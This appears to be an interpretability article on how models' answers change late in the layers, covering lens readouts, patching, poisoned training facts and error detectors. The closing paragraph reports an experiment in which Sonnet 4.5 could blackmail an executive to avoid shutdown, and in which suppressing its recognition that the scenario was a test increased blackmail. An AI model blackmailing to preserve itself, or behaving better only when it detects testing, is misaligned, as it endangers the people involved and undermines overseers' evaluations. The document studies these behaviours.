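For each question, Li and colleagues then found the layer with the sharpest change in the whole distribution and compared the average ratio before and after it. The ratio moved toward the text in 85% of failures and toward the image in 89% of successes. The sharp change came at similar depths in both groups, so its presence alone did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

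The two percentages are less informative than they look. A failure is by definition a case where the model gives the text's answer, so a path that starts near or above zero has to move towards the text, whatever the cause. The more interesting result is that the ratio favoured the image earlier, but this comes from a direct readout like the logit lens, and a bias in that readout could also produce it.

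A correction method gives some evidence against a pure artefact. Let D be the probability of the top token just before the sharp change, and let ρ be the fraction of that probability that remains at the output, capped at 1. The method sets

λ = D(1 − ρ)

and replaces the final logits with a mixture, 1 − λ parts final and λ parts earlier. If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, ρ is 0.125 and λ is 0.7, so the earlier logits get most of the weight. If the token keeps its probability, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

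This raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the contradictory questions from 42.4% to 49.5%, and the other four models also improved. Taking the earlier logits from a fixed layer, 75% of the way through, gave only 45.9%. So the earlier states held some usable information about the image. The results don't show whether the text's answer arrived late through attention or was in the residual stream all along and gained influence late.

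### Outdated facts

A model trained on many years of text may have learned both the former and the current holder of an office. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of officeholder. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the prompt included a date. Each model ranked the older name higher without the date and the newer name higher with it on 4% to 10% of these questions.

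Putting a short date phrase before the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Hossain and colleagues also used activation patching, copying the last token's residual stream at one layer from the run with a date into the run without one. At the best layer, this changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. The best layer was 23 of 28 in the two Qwen models, 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 31 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

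Near the end of the network, the last token's stream holds an almost finished answer, so copying it across should change the output wherever the model made the choice. The patching results therefore do not show that the model chooses the older name in the late layers. The contrast with early layers is more informative. The same patch at layer 2 or 3 changed at most 9% of answers, so the date's influence must reach the last position somewhere between the early and late layers, which is consistent with attention carrying it there.

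Steering along the average difference between the dated and undated runs recovered the newer name in 29% to 62% of cases, compared with 18% to 31% for random vectors of the same length. The gap was large in Qwen2.5-7B (62% against 18%) but small in Llama (38% against 31%). These experiments show where researchers can change the answer, but not that the newer name leads in early layers and loses in late ones.

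### Poisoned facts

In *Layer of Truth*, first posted in October 2025, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 simple facts, with false versions mixed in. They used the logit lens to follow the correct answer's lead over the false one. The middle column below covers models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the last column covers the 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters.

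| Share of false statements | False answers given | Average lead of the correct answer in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

Churina and colleagues describe the fall as a late collapse of the model's beliefs. With 100% false statements, however, the correct answer was already behind in the middle layers, where its average lead was between −0.4 and −0.6. The correct answer was overturned late for only some facts. On the question of which animal runs fastest, "cheetah" led "tiger" by 2 to 3 logits until layer 24, lost its lead at about layer 28 and finished 11.5 behind. On another question, "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9.

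Even the cheetah example may be partly an artifact of the logit lens. At layer 0, before any block had run, the lens already put "cheetah" about 18 logits ahead. The stream at the last position then holds only the embedding of the prompt's last token, which carries no information about what the question asked, so this lead comes from the lens and that token rather than from any knowledge about animals. The later lead of 2 to 3 logits could have the same source.

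Patching in the stream from a clean model restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers. Like patching in the dated run, however, it can copy in a finished answer. Removing single attention heads avoids this problem. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the heads whose removal mattered most were in late layers, while the smallest model also had influential heads as early as layer 1. This is some evidence that late components help to express the false answer in the larger model. But the model had learned that answer in training, and the late layers may simply be where much of the new learning took effect.

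### Repeated flips under noise

Some readouts switch between answers many times across the layers. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three multimodal models whether a named object was in a photograph and used a tuned lens to compare "yes" with "no" at each layer. They counted how often the leading answer changed from one layer to the next. The count rose steadily with the amount of noise in the image, for all three types of noise they tried, and was higher for less prominent objects.

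Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that noise prolongs the model's internal deliberation. A simpler explanation is that weak evidence leaves "yes" and "no" close together, so small changes in the stream or small errors in the lens can reverse their order. Lens errors are also more likely here because the researchers trained the lens on text but applied it to questions about images.

Under heavy noise, the probability of "yes" often stayed fairly high in the middle layers and fell towards the end. If the object was in the original photograph, the earlier answer matches the label. But when noise has hidden the object, "no" may be the more reasonable answer.

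### Overthinking, copy suppression and DoLa

The idea that late layers can spoil a good answer predates these studies. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. Answers read from the early layers with the logit lens were about as accurate after incorrect examples as after correct ones. Beyond a certain depth, accuracy fell after the incorrect examples, so stopping early gave better answers. They called this overthinking and traced part of it to late attention heads that copied the wrong labels from the examples. Removing a few of these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

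This is a fairly clear case of information arriving late through attention, because the researchers tested the components that carried it. The earlier answer was more accurate, but the later one followed the pattern set by the prompt, so which is better depends on the goal.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a late change that usually helps. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, one attention head in GPT-2 small attends to that word and lowers its score, which prevents a lot of needless repetition. This head is one of the two that lower the correct name's score in the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped. The head and the score-lowering neurons that Lad and colleagues found in the last few layers suggest that lowering a leading candidate's score late is part of normal processing.

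DoLa, a decoding method from the same year by Chuang and colleagues, assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind overthinking. It therefore subtracts an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final ones, which amplifies late changes. If DoLa used the state after block 2 of the worked network, it would change the final score from −1 to −1 − 2 = −3, a stronger B. Li and colleagues' correction would give λ = 0.61 and a score of 0.84, which is A. The two methods give opposite answers from the same readings, and the readings aren't enough to determine which answer is right.

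Li and colleagues compared both methods on their contradictory questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Model | No correction | DoLa | Li and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 39.6 | 32.7 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6 | 76.1 | 77.4 |

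DoLa helped four models a little or moderately and made InstructBLIP clearly worse. On a test that asks whether an object is in an image, without misleading text, it helped all five. Amplifying late changes, as DoLa does, and partly undoing them both helped the same four models, which is odd. The two methods may act on different questions or use different earlier layers. Even so, a gain from either one is weak evidence about whether late changes are generally good or bad.

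### Detectors that read the whole path

Another approach is to train a detector on the stream's path through all the layers, without decoding any answer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), by Damirchi and colleagues, uses only the difference between each layer's state and the next, which is the update f_l. It leaves out the states themselves because they contain a lot of detail about wording, which a detector can mistake for a sign of correctness.

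The updates alone don't determine whether the answer changes. If the network in the worked example started at (5, 1) instead of (1, 1), its three updates would be the same, but *a* would be 5, 6 and 3 after successive updates, and the answer would be A throughout.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that restores some of the missing information. It combines the updates with two limited summaries of the state: which of 128 learned regions the answer's last token falls in, and the direction of the stream at six middle-to-late layers. The detector had to pick the correct answer from several that the researchers supplied. On Llama 3.1 8B, after training on one science benchmark, it was right 75.2% of the time on seven other benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for a detector that used only the updates and 64.1% for a linear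 probe on a single layer. With other training data, it beat the updates-only detector by 7 to 10 points and the linear probe by 10 to 21.

The detector worked best with state summaries from the middle third of the network, scoring 75.6%, compared with 69.5% for the last third and 63.7% for the first. Much of the usable information about correctness is therefore present before any late change could happen.

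The detector did less well on factual statements. Choosing the answer to which the language model gave the highest probability worked better on three of the four factual tests, with 72.3% against the detector's 58.2% on one of them. Any proposed error detector should be compared with this method, because output probabilities take almost no computation. The detector also needs labelled training data and only ranks supplied answers against one another, so its scores do not give a false-alarm rate for a single answer. On reasoning tasks it gives a better estimate of whether an answer is wrong, but it does not show whether, where or why the answer changed.

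### A procedure for finding late changes

Each of these studies covers part of what a convincing test would need. The parts fit together as follows.

1. **Choose the candidate answers in advance.** Treat different ways of writing an answer as one candidate, including its option letter, and leave out tokens that only reflect formatting. This stops the normal switch to the output token from counting as a change. The refinement view supports this step, since it treats each layer's reading as a guess at the same question.
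2. **Read the stream with two lenses.** Use the logit lens together with a tuned or Jacobian lens, and ignore their agreement in the last few layers. The circuit view supports this step, because the middle layers may hold support for an answer in a form that only later blocks turn into logits.
3. **Set a margin and a persistence rule.** Let m_l be the earlier candidate's score after block l minus the final candidate's. Count a change only if m_l is at least δ for k blocks in a row and m_L is −δ or lower. With δ = 1 and k = 2, the worked network passes under the logit lens and fails under the Jacobian lens. The refinement view supports this step, because a settled estimate should persist.
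4. **Compare with a matched baseline.** Run prompts with the same format and the same last token that contain no conflict. Subtract their average margin at each layer, and count how often they pass the rule. The path ensemble view supports this step, since late terms can tip a partial sum in any run.
5. **Find the component that wrote the change.** With the final normalisation held fixed, split the late change in the margin among the attention and MLP outputs. The path ensemble view supports adding up these direct contributions, and the circuit view supports tracing what each component read.
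6. **Confirm by patching.** Replace that component's output, not the whole stream, with its output from the matched run, and check whether the earlier answer returns. Repeat with other components as a control. This step rests on the circuit view.

The margin rule handles the rapid flips under noise, and the baseline would have exposed the 18-logit lead for "cheetah" at layer 0. Lenses cannot replace the last two steps. According to a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the Jacobian lens, for example, finds the variables a model is using but reveals little about how the model computes them. Which second lens to use depends on the model. For GPT-2, the tuned lens is safer, given the result in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*.

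Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, give an example of the last two steps in another setting. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in a few words. For each component, they replaced its output in the harmful run with its output in the harmless run and computed

|P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

where each term is the total difference between two next-token distributions. A positive result means that the patch moved the model towards its harmless response. In six small Qwen and Llama models, the late MLPs gave positive values, reaching about 0.15 in one of them, while most attention layers gave values near zero.

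This suggests that the late MLPs write the difference. However, the paired requests also differ in topic, so part of the movement may have nothing to do with harm. A test of late answer changes can reduce this problem by comparing only the candidates' scores. Attention may also have supplied the information the MLPs used, even if its value is near zero. Several heads may carry the same information, and self-repair can hide the loss of any one of them.

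### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a model's responses involve a late change away from a correct answer. A detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. Among 10,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

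A patching step could improve this a lot. If it kept 90% of the real cases and rejected 90% of the false ones, 81 real cases and about 50 false ones would remain, so 62% of the alarms would be real. Adding a second lens should help less, because both lenses read the same stream and may share some errors.

Hossain and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a probe to recognise questions on which a model would prefer an outdated name. Such questions made up 2% to 7% of their test questions. The probe performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about 3% to 10% of the questions it flagged were correct detections. All their steering success rates therefore depend on the researchers already knowing which questions involved a conflict.

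Even after confirming that a model changed its answer late, a researcher needs outside evidence, such as a label or a reliable source, to decide whether the earlier or later answer is better. Late changes should improve answers more often than they harm them, because training adjusts the blocks to lower the final loss. For example, when GPT-2 XL completed "pie in the", a rule that restored earlier answers would have replaced "sky" with "pudding" or "mouth".

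A late change also does not show that the model concealed anything. Evidence of concealment has to connect what the model represents to what it does and what it leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to this in an experiment that put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an executive. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so recognising that the scenario was artificial had been suppressing some bad behaviour. This recognition appeared in the middle layers, long before any answer, and involved no late change. The unaltered model also disclosed it, stating in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs.
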